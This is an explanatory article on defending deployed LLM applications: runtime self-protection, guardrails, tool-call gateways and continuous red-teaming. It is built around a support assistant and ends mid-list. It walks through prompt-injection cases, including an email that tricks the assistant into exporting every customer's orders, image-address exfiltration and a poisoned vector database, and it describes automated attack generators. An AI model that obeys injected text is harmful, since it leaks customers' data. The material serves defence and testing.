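# Runtime Self-Protection and Continuous Red-Teaming for Deployed LLM Applications

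## What an LLM application is and where its defences sit

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply. It includes the prompts, retrieved documents, tools and surrounding code. Chatbots, coding assistants and systems that search a company's documents are all LLM applications. If the model chooses which actions to take, such as searching a database or sending a message, the application is also an agent.

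Attackers can reach LLM applications through the text the model reads and through the ordinary code around it. The three main defences are blocking attacks while the application runs, repeatedly attacking one's own application after release, and testing it before release. Each practice has advocates who would fund it first. Each defence can catch different attacks depending on where it meets a request, so this section follows one request from start to finish.

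### One request through a support assistant

An online shop might have a customer-support assistant that reads incoming email, queries the orders database and sends replies. A customer writes to ask where her parcel is.

The application fetches her message through a connector, the code that links it to the mail server. It places the message below a system prompt, the standing instructions from the shop's developers to be polite, follow the returns policy and discuss only the sender's own orders. It then searches the shop's help pages and adds the passages that best match her question. Developers call this step retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The passages usually come from a vector database, which stores texts as lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. The application also adds plain-language descriptions of two tools, one that looks up orders and one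 that sends email.

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text. The software developer Simon Willison explains that models often take their input in a template, with short reserved markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn begins.

The model cannot run a database query itself. It replies with a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the lookup function and supplies the customer's number. The application's code reads this request, runs the query under the application's own database account, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model then replies with another tool call, to send an email with the delivery date. One question about a parcel may take several such rounds.

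A second email opens with a complaint about a late delivery. Further down, in a paragraph addressed to the assistant, the attacker claims that an audit is under way and asks it to export all other customers' orders to the address below. If the model complies, it requests a lookup with no customer number, the application runs it, and the model then requests an email to the attacker with the results attached. No component has malfunctioned in the usual sense, since the query is valid, the database account has permission to read the whole table, and the mail server delivers what it receives. The attack works only if the model follows the paragraph and the application lets one support email set off a query across every customer, so defenders can work on either condition.

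### Attacks through meaning and attacks through code

The audit email is an example of prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, for instance in a chat window on the shop's website. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the application reads, such as an email or a web page. An email to a support assistant is a borderline case because the sender is also the person the assistant serves, but it is usually called indirect because the application fetches the message as content to process. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives a simpler example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the screening system to approve it for interview.

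An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes attacks on what an agent obeys from attacks on what it believes. If an attacker plants false evidence in a source that the agent trusts, the agent plans sensibly from false information. *Runtime conventional security threats*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, describes a customer-support case in which an adversary sends a request containing an invented returns policy. One agent saves a summary of the request to a shared vector database, and other agents then quote the invented policy to other customers until somebody finds the entry and removes it.

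Other attacks have little to do with language. An LLM application is an IT system, as OWASP's guidance points out, and can have the same flaws as any other. Suppose the shop's lookup function builds its database query by pasting the order number into a line of SQL, the standard language for databases. An attacker who enters SQL commands instead of an order number may be able to read or alter the table. This flaw, called SQL injection, long predates LLMs, and the attacker only needs the model to pass the input along. Similar flaws can occur in the framework that assembles prompts and interprets tool calls, or in the connector to the mail server. Flaws in published software often receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OWASP (2026) includes these numbers where they apply in its round-up of incidents from January to April.

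Some conventional attacks do more damage because a model is present. For example, a vector database holds lists of numbers from which attackers who steal a copy can recover some of the original text. OWASP cites research in which attackers recovered about 50 to 70 per cent of the words in the original sentences, and up to 92 per cent of short texts exactly, and it warns companies against rating such a leak as minor.

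An attacker can also combine the two families, using prompt injection to make the model write something that exploits a flaw elsewhere. In an OWASP example, an attacker manipulates a model into producing JavaScript, which then runs in a reader's browser and sends data to a third party. A less noticeable version puts the data in the web address of an image. When someone on the shop's staff opens the assistant's draft, the browser requests the image and so sends a customer's details to the attacker's server. A filter that looks only for suspicious instructions in incoming email, or a scanner that looks only for flawed code, covers only half of such an attack.

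Security practitioners rank prompt injection as the larger concern. It came first for the third year running in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, published on 4 August 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that few incidents have been recorded. The ranking rests mainly on a community vote. For the 2026 edition OWASP also analysed real incidents for the first time, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, reports that the vote and the incident data disagreed in places. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what practitioners fear than of how often attackers succeed. Excessive agency ranked third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The shop's assistant has problems with both prompt injection and excessive agency,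 which is broadly the danger of giving a model more power to act than its job requires.

### Why a model cannot firmly separate instructions from data

Engineers have met this kind of problem before. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control commands on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. The lasting fix was a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, that moved the commands to a separate channel. SQL injection has a similar fix. A programmer can send the database a fixed query with a blank for the customer's order number, and send the number separately. The database then treats the order number as a value, whatever characters it contains.

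An LLM has no such second channel. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes a specialist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is the short unit of text that a model reads and writes. Xu and colleagues describe the same weakness at the level of the application, which merges the system prompt, the help pages and the stranger's email into one context. The model has no verifiable record of where each passage came from or how much authority it carries.

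The markers in the chat template provide only partial protection. In a careless application, an attacker could type a marker's characters into an email to fake the start of a new turn. Willison describes an application that prevents this by reserving a number for each genuine marker and encoding the same characters in untrusted text as ordinary tokens. This does not stop the audit paragraph, which contains no forged marker and sits inside a correctly labelled email. The model must still read that email closely to answer it.

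The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* covers several remedies under research, including detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and marking the data for the model. The agency objects that all of them impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

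This argument is about what can be guaranteed, not how often attacks succeed. A well-trained model might ignore the audit paragraph 99 times in 100, but the shop would still have no guarantee about the hundredth email. An attacker can also easily reword the paragraph and send it again.

The NCSC therefore prefers to compare the LLM to a confused deputy, an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. In this case, an attacker who isn't allowed to read any orders can read them through the assistant, which has access to all of them. On this view, the agency advises developers in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* to try to reduce both the likelihood of a successful injection and the damage it would do, and to consider not using an LLM where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

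### The three practices

Runtime protection is any control that acts while the application serves real requests. A gateway or LLM firewall sits in front of the application, where it scans the email before it reaches the model and may scan the reply before it leaves. Runtime application self-protection (RASP) is security code inside the running application. It inspects sensitive operations, such as database queries, and can block them by intercepting the function call before it runs. A gateway can check the wording of the audit email, while RASP can detect that the application is about to read every customer's orders, however the email was worded.

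Runtime controls also differ in how they decide. A guardrail is a classifier, rule or second model that judges whether an input or output is allowed. Here, it would typically estimate whether the email looks like an injection attempt. A policy check is a fixed rule that allows or denies an operation by its type, arguments, user or data source, without judging the meaning of text. For example, the shop could require every order lookup to include the sender's own customer number. That rule would stop the export even if the claim about the audit led the model to attempt it. OWASP recommends checking the agent's role and task at every tool call. In its invented example, a user makes a coding agent less cautious over eight turns, but a restriction on the agent's file access blocks the resulting command.

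Red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system to find its failures. The shop's testers would write many variants of their own audit emails and see which ones extract orders. In continuous red-teaming, they repeat this after release, on a schedule, after changes, or both. Red-teaming produces a list of failures but doesn't block attacks itself, so its value depends on someone fixing those failures.

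Pre-deployment testing is security testing whose result can delay or stop a release. The testers may send the same emails as before, but a failure found before release can keep the assistant away from real customers and their data. The two kinds of testing can overlap. If the shop replaces its model every few weeks and attacks each new version before switching over, that work is both continuous red-teaming of the service and pre-deployment testing of the update. When the shop doesn't control the change, for example when a supplier alters a hosted model without notice, there may be no release to hold back.

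### The life cycle and the product categories

OWASP divides the life of an LLM application into nine stages, and its online directory, the *AI Security Landscape*, sorts commercial and open-source products by stage. The table gives the number of products at each stage. Its examples of security work are based on *AI Security Solutions for LLM & GenAI Apps*, a summary of the OWASP scheme by the consultancy Elevate. The exception is continuous red-teaming, which has no stage of its own and fits best under operation and monitoring.

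| Stage | Products listed | Security work at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and plan | 45 | Threat modelling, review of model suppliers |
| Augment and fine-tune data | 27 | Checks on data sources and vector databases |
| Develop and experiment | 55 | Code scanning, secure coding |
| Test and evaluate | 110 | Pre-deployment testing |
| Release | 23 | Decision to ship, on the test results |
| Deploy | 59 | Configuration of gateways and firewalls |
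| Operate | 85 | RASP, guardrails, continuous red-teaming |
| Monitor | 93 | Analysis of model behaviour, continuous red-teaming |
| Govern | 71 | Audits, compliance tracking |

The directory contains 238 commercial and 40 open-source products, so the average product appears at about two stages. These figures measure which products are available, not how many companies use them or how well they work.

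RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* divides the life cycle differently, into four stages (design, develop, deploy, operate). It deliberately repeats some controls in several stages because a gap at any stage can undermine the whole system. Vendors also have commercial reasons to blur the stages. In its OWASP entry, the firm Alice describes its WonderSuite as combining testing before launch, guardrails at runtime and continuous red-teaming in production. Buyers of such a package do not have to choose between the three practices, but their staff still have to decide how to divide their time among them.

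As of May 2026, OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape* directory also labelled products by function, with separate tags for "Runtime Application Self-Protection" (RASP), "LLM Guardrails" and "LLM Enabled Web Application Firewall". Some products had only one of the three tags. Dynamo AI's DynamoGuard had the guardrails tag, and the Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit had the firewall tag. Products with the RASP tag were harder to tell apart from the others, since Noma Security's had all three tags and those of Preamble, Pillar Security, Blueteam AI and Aim Security had both the RASP and guardrails tags. Blueteam's product is called a gateway, which normally means a control in front of the application. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the RASP tag alone whether a product contains code that runs inside the application and can stop a database query, and has to ask the vendor which operations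 the product intercepts.

OWASP describes the directory as a community resource and states that it is not an endorsement. It is open to contributions, which reviewers check for accuracy. Each entry lists a product's stages, its tags and the OWASP risks it addresses, but no test results showing that it stopped an attack. Vendors can still use the association with OWASP in their advertising. Aqua Security, for instance, advertises that its platform covers five of the stages, which it calls the most critical in the OWASP framework.

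To decide where to spend, buyers need evidence on three questions that no product category can settle. They need to know how many attacks runtime protection stops when the attacker can detect it and adapt, and how quickly test results go out of date as the model, the tools and the known attacks change. They also need to know whether layers of defence fail independently, so that one catches what another misses, or fail together on the same attack.

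## The case for protection inside the running application

Advocates of runtime self-protection argue that running inside the application gives it an advantage over firewalls and source code scanners. It can identify the user, the origin of a piece of data and the exact operation about to run, and it can still stop that operation. A firewall inspects requests as they arrive, and a scanner checks the source code before anyone uses the application. Because runtime protection checks what the application is about to do, it may also block an attack on a flaw that nobody has found yet.

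### From Gartner's term to working products

The idea predates LLM applications. Joseph Feiman, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, coined the term runtime application self-protection (RASP) in 2012, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Growth of Runtime Application Self Protection*. Gartner's glossary entry, *Runtime application self-protection (RASP)*, defines it as technology that can control an application's execution and prevent attacks in real time, so a tool that only watches and reports is not RASP.

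In Computer Weekly's *RASP helps apps protect themselves, but is it ready for the enterprise?*, Feiman argued that the network perimeter was disappearing and that defences at the edge of a company's network become less reliable as people move around with mobile devices. Not everyone shared his enthusiasm, and companies had spent an estimated $9.1 billion on firewalls and intrusion prevention the year before.

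Early products had a narrower range than the definition suggests. Saha and Sanyal (2014), in *Application Layer Intrusion Detection with Combination of Explicit-Rule-Based and Machine Learning Algorithms*, observed that most concentrated on SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page that other people open. Lane (2016), in *Understanding and Selecting RASP*, reported that every software team in his firm's research that practised continuous deployment, where each change goes live automatically, had asked about RASP. They were probably interested because such teams have little time for a long security test before each release.

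### A hooked database call, step by step

RASP must install hooks in an application before it can check anything. Aliyun's *OpenRASP浅析*, a technical walkthrough in Chinese, explains how OpenRASP, a free product Baidu launched in 2017, does this in Java applications. When the server starts, a helper program rewrites the application's compiled code so that calls to sensitive functions, such as database queries, file access and system commands, pass through a check first. The detection rules are separate scripts, so Baidu does not have to rewrite them for each programming language.

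*Protect your applications from zero-day attacks with Datadog Exploit Prevention* (Papazian and McGarvey, 2024) follows one query through monitoring company Datadog's RASP product. A visitor opens a profile page with the login name iclover, and the Datadog library inside the application examines this parameter. The application then builds a query for the user with that name and calls the database function, where a hook catches the query before it leaves the application.

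Next, the hook must determine whether untrusted input has reached the query. The thorough method is taint tracking. In the version by Scull Pupo, Nicolay and Gonzalez Boix (2021), each value in the program carries a hidden true-or-false mark. If the program combines two values and either is marked true, the result is marked true as well. When the program calls a function listed as a sensitive destination, the security code checks the marks on the arguments and can halt the program. Scull Pupo and colleagues use the marks to stop secrets from leaving a web page, but the same method can track untrusted input to a database. Taint tracking slows the application, however, and Datadog leaves it out. Datadog's library instead searches the finished query for text that matches a request parameter.

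Finding iclover in the query doesn't prove an attack, since the developers meant to put it there. According to Datadog's *App and API Protection*, the library then parses the query before it runs and checks whether the parameter occupies more than one SQL token (a word or symbol of the database language). A name in quotation marks is a single token. In the example attack, the visitor enters a closing quotation mark followed by OR 1 = 1, and the parameter becomes several tokens, including a condition that is true for every row. The altered query would return all users instead of one.

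The operator chooses the response in advance. Datadog can be set to do nothing, monitor or block, and in blocking mode its library aborts the request before the query reaches the database. Responses can also act on the user. Saha and Sanyal list disabling the requested function and locking the account, and some products can end the session. Datadog's alert also includes the location of the faulty code, so developers can repair it while the hook serves as a virtual patch.

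The hook worked without any information about this page's flaw. This is what vendors mean by protection against unknown, or zero-day, vulnerabilities, and the promise is reasonable for familiar kinds of flaw. Datadog's *Exploit Prevention* covers four kinds of exploit: SQL injection, command injection, tricking the server into opening restricted files, and tricking it into sending requests to other systems. It can catch a new flaw of these kinds, but it has no rule for an entirely new kind.

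A web application firewall (WAF), which filters requests in front of the application, can also analyse SQL. Fortinet's *Syntax-based SQL injection detection* describes how the FortiWeb firewall turns a visitor's input into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammar, and compares it with the trees of standard SQL statements. RASP has the finished query, whereas the firewall has only the input and must infer what the application will do with it.

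*Low-level RASP* (Li, Li and Lin, 2023), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, compares the information available to three defences against one attack, in which a line of text makes a Java application contact the attacker's server. The firewall receives the text and has to recognise it or one of its variants. A monitor on the host machine detects a network request from the application's process, but not the reason for it. RASP has access to the text, the Java function that ran and the request that followed.

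Saha and Sanyal add that a WAF usually has no access to the user's privilege level, so it has trouble detecting unauthorised requests for administrator functions. They still recommend WAFs for applications that went live without built-in defences. A system outside the application can also detect patterns across several applications, such as a group of users becoming unusually active at once.

### What changes when a model makes the request

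Conventional RASP is still useful in an LLM application. If a customer of the online shop enters SQL commands in place of an order number and the model passes them on, a hook on the database call may detect that the input spans several SQL tokens instead of one. Datadog's method may miss SQL commands that arrive by email, however, because it compares the query with the parameters of a web request, and an email that a connector fetches from a mail server may not count as a parameter.

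The audit email, which asks the assistant to export every customer's orders, leaves no such trace. The model copies none of the attacker's words into the query. It requests a lookup with no customer number, and the shop's code builds a valid query with exactly the structure the developers wrote. In an application where the model writes its own SQL, there is no intended query to compare with.

Taint tracking has the opposite problem, because the model writes its tool calls from a single context that mixes trusted and untrusted text. A rule that marks everything derived from untrusted text would mark every tool call the assistant makes after opening an email. Blocking all of those calls would also block the reply about the parcel.

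Datadog offers protection against prompt injection and tool misuse through a separate product, AI Guard, which its documentation lists as a preview. Other developers have also kept the hook but changed the test it applies. They can place the hook at more points than before, because a request now passes through retrieved text and a model before it becomes an operation.

### Input and retrieved text

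In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a security layer for agents that they compare to HTTPS. The contributors come from companies including Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and the security vendor Wallarm. Their framework has five controls, four of which work through the text the model reads.

With authenticated prompts, the application uses each input's origin, content and metadata to compute a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes. The application can then reject an input that somebody has altered since it arrived. Security boundaries are tags that separate users' messages and tool results from the developers' instructions. In-context defences are standing instructions to the model to treat tagged content as untrusted and ignore any commands inside it. Codified policies add the application's own rules, for example that it may read emails but not send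 them.

Neelou and colleagues apply these controls to a case very close to the shop's, in which an emailed injection tells an assistant to extract a customer list and send it to the attacker. The audit email would get a valid hash, since nobody tampered with it after it arrived. The hash helps staff trace which email set off which query, but it does not stop the query. The tags and standing orders may get the model to ignore the paragraph about the audit, but they may also fail, because they still depend on the model's compliance. Neelou and colleagues criticise earlier defences for the same dependence, yet they list uneven compliance between models among their own paper's limitations.

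The fifth control, a behaviour certificate, does not depend on the model. It is a machine-readable list of the tools and files an agent may use and the actions it may take, and code in the application enforces it when the agent calls a function. For the emailed injection, Neelou and colleagues suggest a certificate that limits the scope of customer queries. The shop's certificate could limit lookups to the sender's own orders, which would stop the export. They also suggest human review of emails to addresses outside the company, but this suits an internal assistant better than the shop's, because the shop's customers all have outside addresses.

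The paper claims that in-context defences significantly reduce the attack success rate without adding delay, but it reports no measurements of either. The case for the certificate relies on its logic, which is strong if the certificate is written correctly.

Retrieved text needs a different check. A2AS can tag a passage from the shop's vector database so the model can identify its source, but the tags don't verify the content. An invented returns policy would still be correctly labelled. A hook on the retrieval function could look up who wrote the entry and accept only text that shop staff have approved.

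### Signals inside the model

A check can also read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to detect when a model is producing a certain kind of content. Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, break the activations into many features, some of which respond to a single concept.

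*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that uses such signals to block output. Its name and design come from Linux Security Modules, which place hooks in the core of the operating system just before a program gets access to a file or other internal object. Linux developers preferred that position because a check at the outer boundary can lack context. Zhang and colleagues think guardrails outside the model have a similar handicap, since they check its text without access to the computation that produced it. This is the same argument as the one for RASP, applied to the model rather than the whole application.

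In this system, the operator installs detectors, which turn activations into scores, and a policy, which sets thresholds for those scores and when to check them. Any rule can refuse or end a response, and no rule can override another's refusal. A release gate holds back the text until the required checks have finished.

The system must also keep each score attached to the right request, because a model server processes many users' requests together. When Zhang and colleagues tested the service without this bookkeeping but with the same detectors and rules, it released 878 responses to harmful requests that it had previously refused.

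Their main results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the policy cut the attack success rate from 39.4 to 3.3 per cent. False refusals rose from 0.8 to 3.1 per cent on XSTest, a set of safe questions that can look dangerous. For kinds of harmful request that the team had not used during development, the attack success rate fell from 36.2 to 2.2 per cent. Under HarmBench's own classifier, which is stricter, the rate fell from 50.1 to 8.4 per cent. Compared with Llama Guard 3, a widely used guardrail that reads the finished response, the internal policy let through about half as much harmful content but refused more safe questions.

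These are all the developers' own figures, and they concern users who ask a model for harmful content in a single message. The tests did not cover retrieved documents, tool results, or attackers who shape their text to evade a particular detector. Zhang and colleagues cite other research in which probes detected a model drifting from its user's task after it read injected instructions. They suggest such a probe could stop a response before it reaches the tools. This might catch the audit email, but they have not tested this use. The shop would also have to run the model on its own servers, because it could not install detectors in a model it rents from a supplier.

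### Tool calls

A tool call turns the model's text into an action, so a check at that point does not need to decide whether an email looks suspicious. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source system that checks every tool call before it runs. A developer adds two lines of code to load a library into the application, and the library modifies the client software that connects to the model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service, the gateway.

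The gateway first extracts all the text from the arguments, including text inside nested structures, where an attacker might hide it. It compares this text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as SQL injection, dangerous system commands and leaks of personal data. It then checks the call against the operator's policies, which are written in JSON Schema, a standard format for specifying which fields a piece of data must contain and what form they may take. The gateway returns allow, block or pending, and a pending call waits for a human reviewer. A signed log records every decision, and each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one so that later tampering can be detected.

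The patterns would probably miss the shop's export, because a lookup with no customer number contains no suspicious text. A policy requiring the number would block that lookup. But an attacker could ask for another customer's orders by number, and that call would have the right format. Blocking it requires knowing whose email the assistant is answering. The advocates' point about context matters most here, because the application has that information and the gateway has it only if the application passes it on.

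A pattern for personal data might match a call to send the stolen orders, but it might also match every ordinary reply, since each one includes a customer's email address.

Yuan and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks they collected. The attacks came from published techniques that Aegis's rules also target, so the result mainly confirms that the rules catch the attacks they were written for. Even if the 48 were a random sample of real attacks, blocking all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6 per cent. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants.

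Aegis also flagged 6 of 500 legitimate calls, or 1.2 per cent. If the shop's assistant made 3,000 calls a day, that would be 36 false alarms a day. All six were SQL queries containing OR, which resembled the injection pattern. Datadog's method would have more information to work with in these cases, because it checks whether the user's input introduced the OR.

Prempti applies similar checks to coding agents, which read files and run commands on a developer's own machine. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes it as an experimental project from the team behind Falco, an open-source tool that detects suspicious behaviour on servers. Before each tool call, a hook sends the details to Falco, which runs beside the agent and checks them against its rules. Falco then allows the call, denies it or requires the developer to approve it. If Falco denies the call, the agent receives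 a reason it can pass on to the user.

The default rules deny access to password files and cloud credentials, and require approval before the agent touches files outside the project folder. One rule blocks commands that send text to a shell, the program that executes system commands, because attackers often use this method to run code from the internet. Developers can start in monitor mode, which logs verdicts without enforcing them, and adjust the rules before they switch on blocking. CNCF gives no measurements of attacks stopped, false positives or delay.

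Prempti so far supports only Claude Code, a coding agent, so the shop could not use it for its support assistant. A rule in the same style could still block any lookup without a customer number. Like Aegis, such a rule would need extra information to distinguish one customer's request from another's.

### Output

A check on the assistant's reply comes too late to stop the export, because the orders have already left through the email tool, and the reply may be just a note that the audit is complete. For other attacks, the output is the best place to intervene. When a draft hides a customer's details in an image address, the staff member's browser sends the request that leaks them, so a hook on the application's network calls would miss it. An output check could remove every image address that points outside the shop's website.

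The table compares three attacks on the same assistant and shows how the best place for a check varies.

| Place of the check | SQL commands in an order number | Customer details in an image address | Invented returns policy in the vector database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Sometimes, if a filter recognises the SQL | Sometimes, if a filter recognises the instruction | Rarely, as the request looks ordinary |
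| Retrieved text | Not involved | Not involved | Yes, by rejecting unapproved authors |
| Model internals | Untested | Untested | Unlikely, as the model is following its sources |
| Tool call | Yes, by accepting only a plain number | Only if the lookup goes beyond the sender's orders | No, as the call is valid |
| Structure of the database query | Yes | No | No |
| Output | Partly, by withholding stolen data | Yes, by removing the address | Rarely, as the reply looks ordinary |

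### Where products make their decisions

A product can run inside an application and still use little of the information available there, so buyers who accept the case for in-application protection need to check both where a product runs and what it monitors. Datadog's library, for example, makes its decisions inside the application. Its in-app WAF looks for malicious patterns in the incoming request, while its Exploit Prevention feature also tracks the queries and file accesses that follow.

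Other products run their checks outside the application. Aegis has a library inside the application, but a separate gateway service issues the verdict. Prempti, which CNCF presents as runtime security, runs its rules in a program beside the agent.

A check outside the application can work well if it receives enough information. Saha and Sanyal made this point in 2014, describing an application that sends the relevant context to an outside system and waits for its decision. A buyer can therefore ask the vendor what the outside service receives with each call. The service can apply the same rule as code inside the application if it receives the user's identity, the source of the data and the complete operation, but with only text it can do little more than a firewall.

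### Delay and gaps in coverage

Published figures suggest that automated checks add little delay to an LLM application compared with the time the model takes to respond. Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. They put a typical model response at between 1 and 30 seconds. Their gateway ran on a local installation, so one in a distant data centre would add network time. Zhang and colleagues report that their server kept at least 96 per cent of its normal output with the internal checks switched on. A2AS adds text to every prompt, which uses more tokens. Human approval is far slower than any of these, and an assistant that needs it often would lose much of its value.

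Gaps in coverage are a more serious problem, since a hook protects only the calls that pass through it. Datadog's table of supported languages shows no command injection protection for Go, PHP or Ruby, so a company with services in several languages might buy the product and still have applications without it. Li and colleagues argue that most security teams lack the resources to build RASP separately for each language. Their design shares most of its code across languages, and they report that each new language needs fewer than 300 additional lines.

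LLM applications change often, so new gaps can open after installation. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a refund tool. Aegis intercepts the model's replies rather than wrapping individual tools, so it would automatically catch any refund calls that went through the same client software. It would not catch a call that a developer wrote directly to the payment service, a case that Yuan and colleagues exclude from what Aegis defends against. The shop would also need a new policy, because the general patterns don't cover excessive refunds.

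One remedy is to block anything that the security code does not recognise. An A2AS certificate could list the approved tools, so that the refund tool would not work until somebody added it. Zhang and colleagues take this approach with their server, which will not start in a configuration they have not verified. A gap then breaks a feature, so staff usually notice it before an attacker can use it. The drawback is that developers have to update the security settings with every change.

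Scull Pupo and colleagues point out a different limit. In their example, a web page leaks a user's password only if the password is at least eight characters long and contains a number and a symbol. A runtime check stops the leak when it happens, but it cannot reveal the flaw until someone uses such a password. This matters little for protection, since code that never runs cannot leak anything, but it is a serious limit for finding flaws, and they recommend scanning the source code as well.

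### When a check gives no answer

A check can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The application must then either let the operation proceed (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Failing open keeps the service running but gives attackers a reason to overload the check. The same overload can shut down the service if the application fails closed, although the data stays protected.

Zhang and colleagues' server fails closed when a check breaks. When they deliberately removed the required signals from 416 requests, it returned a fixed refusal every time. They treat responses that end before a check is due as a separate case, and the operator must decide whether to release or refuse them. Many short answers fall into this category under the policy that uses less compute, which checks a response once, after 64 tokens. A sentence telling a customer that her parcel will arrive on Tuesday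 is well under 64 tokens, so the shop would need the other policy, which checks after every token. On the same model, that policy refused 5.2 per cent of safe questions, compared with 3.1 per cent for the single check.

Aegis's gateway also flags a tool call as suspicious if it contains too much nested data to examine fully. When a call needs human approval, the agent stops and the library checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. The main text of the paper does not specify what happens if no decision arrives in that time. At a company with no reviewer on duty overnight, that default would determine the outcome of every call awaiting approval.

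A single default for the whole application is probably a mistake. If a check times out, the shop could let the assistant search the public help pages, because a wrong decision there exposes nothing. It should block customer order lookups, refunds and outgoing emails, and pass the conversation to a member of staff.

### Sharing a process with the attacker

Advocates most value placing protection inside the application, but the strongest technical objection is that the protection then shares a process, and therefore memory, with whatever it protects. Li and colleagues, who support RASP, warn that an attacker who can already run code in a Java application may be able to switch the protection off, give it false context or bypass its hooks through a lower layer of the system.

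They respond by moving the hooks into the native code beneath Java, which they say Java code cannot currently alter. They report a year of stable operation in applications written in four languages. Moving the hooks makes an attack harder, but the hooks remain in the application's process, so an attacker who gains control of native code could presumably tamper with them too.

A monitor in the operating system is harder to reach from a compromised application, and it also detects actions that the application never declares. CNCF gives the example of a coding agent that writes, compiles and runs a malicious program. Prempti receives the commands to compile and run it, but no record of what the program does afterwards. To capture that activity, CNCF recommends Falco's instrumentation in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which observes the program's requests to the system directly.

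This monitor lacks the context that RASP has. During the export, the operating system would record the shop's assistant connecting to the database and then to the mail server, as the assistant does for every customer. That record would not show whether the assistant had retrieved one customer's orders or everyone's.

How serious the objection is depends on what the attacker can do. The audit email contains only text, which can mislead the model but cannot rewrite a hook's memory. For an assistant with two fixed tools, a check in the same process is a reasonable defence against prompt injection. The risk is greater if a flaw in the connector lets an attacker run code, or if the agent runs programs the model has written. Such programs should run in a separate, restricted environment, and CNCF describes Prempti as a complement to this kind of isolation, not a replacement.

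The shop could also put a second monitor between the application and its database. MITRE D3FEND's *Database Query String Analysis*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, describes systems that collect queries from network traffic and look for commands that are unusual for a given user role. An attacker who took over the assistant's process could not simply switch off such a monitor. The monitor could detect when an account that normally reads one customer's orders requests the whole table, but it would probably miss a request for one other customer's orders, because that query has the same form as the usual ones.

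## The case for red-teaming the application continuously after release

A runtime control that works when first installed may not work a year later. Advocates of continuous red-teaming argue that the application, its model and the attacks against it all change after launch. A test covers only the system and attacks that existed at the time, so only repeated testing can show the system's current weaknesses.

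### What changes after launch

Developers also change the application after release. Once the online shop's assistant has a refund tool, for example, an injected paragraph can cost the shop money as well as leak orders. Parts that nobody updates can become dangerous too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing application that still used an old version of FFmpeg, a common media program. Microsoft's AI red team found a flaw in this component, not in the AI model, that could let an attacker reach the service's internal systems by uploading a specially made video file.

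The model changes too, and a more capable one isn't necessarily harder to attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind has attacked successive versions of its Gemini models since early 2024. The models' general abilities improved greatly in that time, but their resistance to indirect prompt injection did not keep pace. Some versions that followed instructions better were easier to attack. One reason, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, is that a larger model may decode and obey an instruction disguised in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, while a small model may not understand it.

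People start attacking a product as soon as it is public. Fortune (2025) reported that users were sharing successful prompt injections against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, in the month of its launch. One user showed that a web page could make the agent overwrite the clipboard with a malicious link, which the victim might later paste.

Attackers can also improve while the model stays the same. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios it had not met in training, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. The human testers' results alone would have made GPT-5.1 seem much safer against this kind of attacker than it was.

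### One round of attacks, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the harm they fear and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. For the shop, one goal could be to make the assistant send a customer's orders to somebody else. The goal has to be this specific because testers couldn't tell whether an attack had succeeded if the goal were only to "make the assistant misbehave".

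The testers then need attacks. They can write them by hand, take them from a published collection or let software generate them. Shi and colleagues built four generators:

- In the actor-critic method, one model proposes an injection, the target returns the probability that it will work, and another model suggests improvements.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several variations, keeps those whose results come closest to the tool call the attacker wants, and varies those again.
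- Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps the ones that make success more likely.
- Linear generation rewrites successful attacks into thousands of variants, which Google used mainly as training material.

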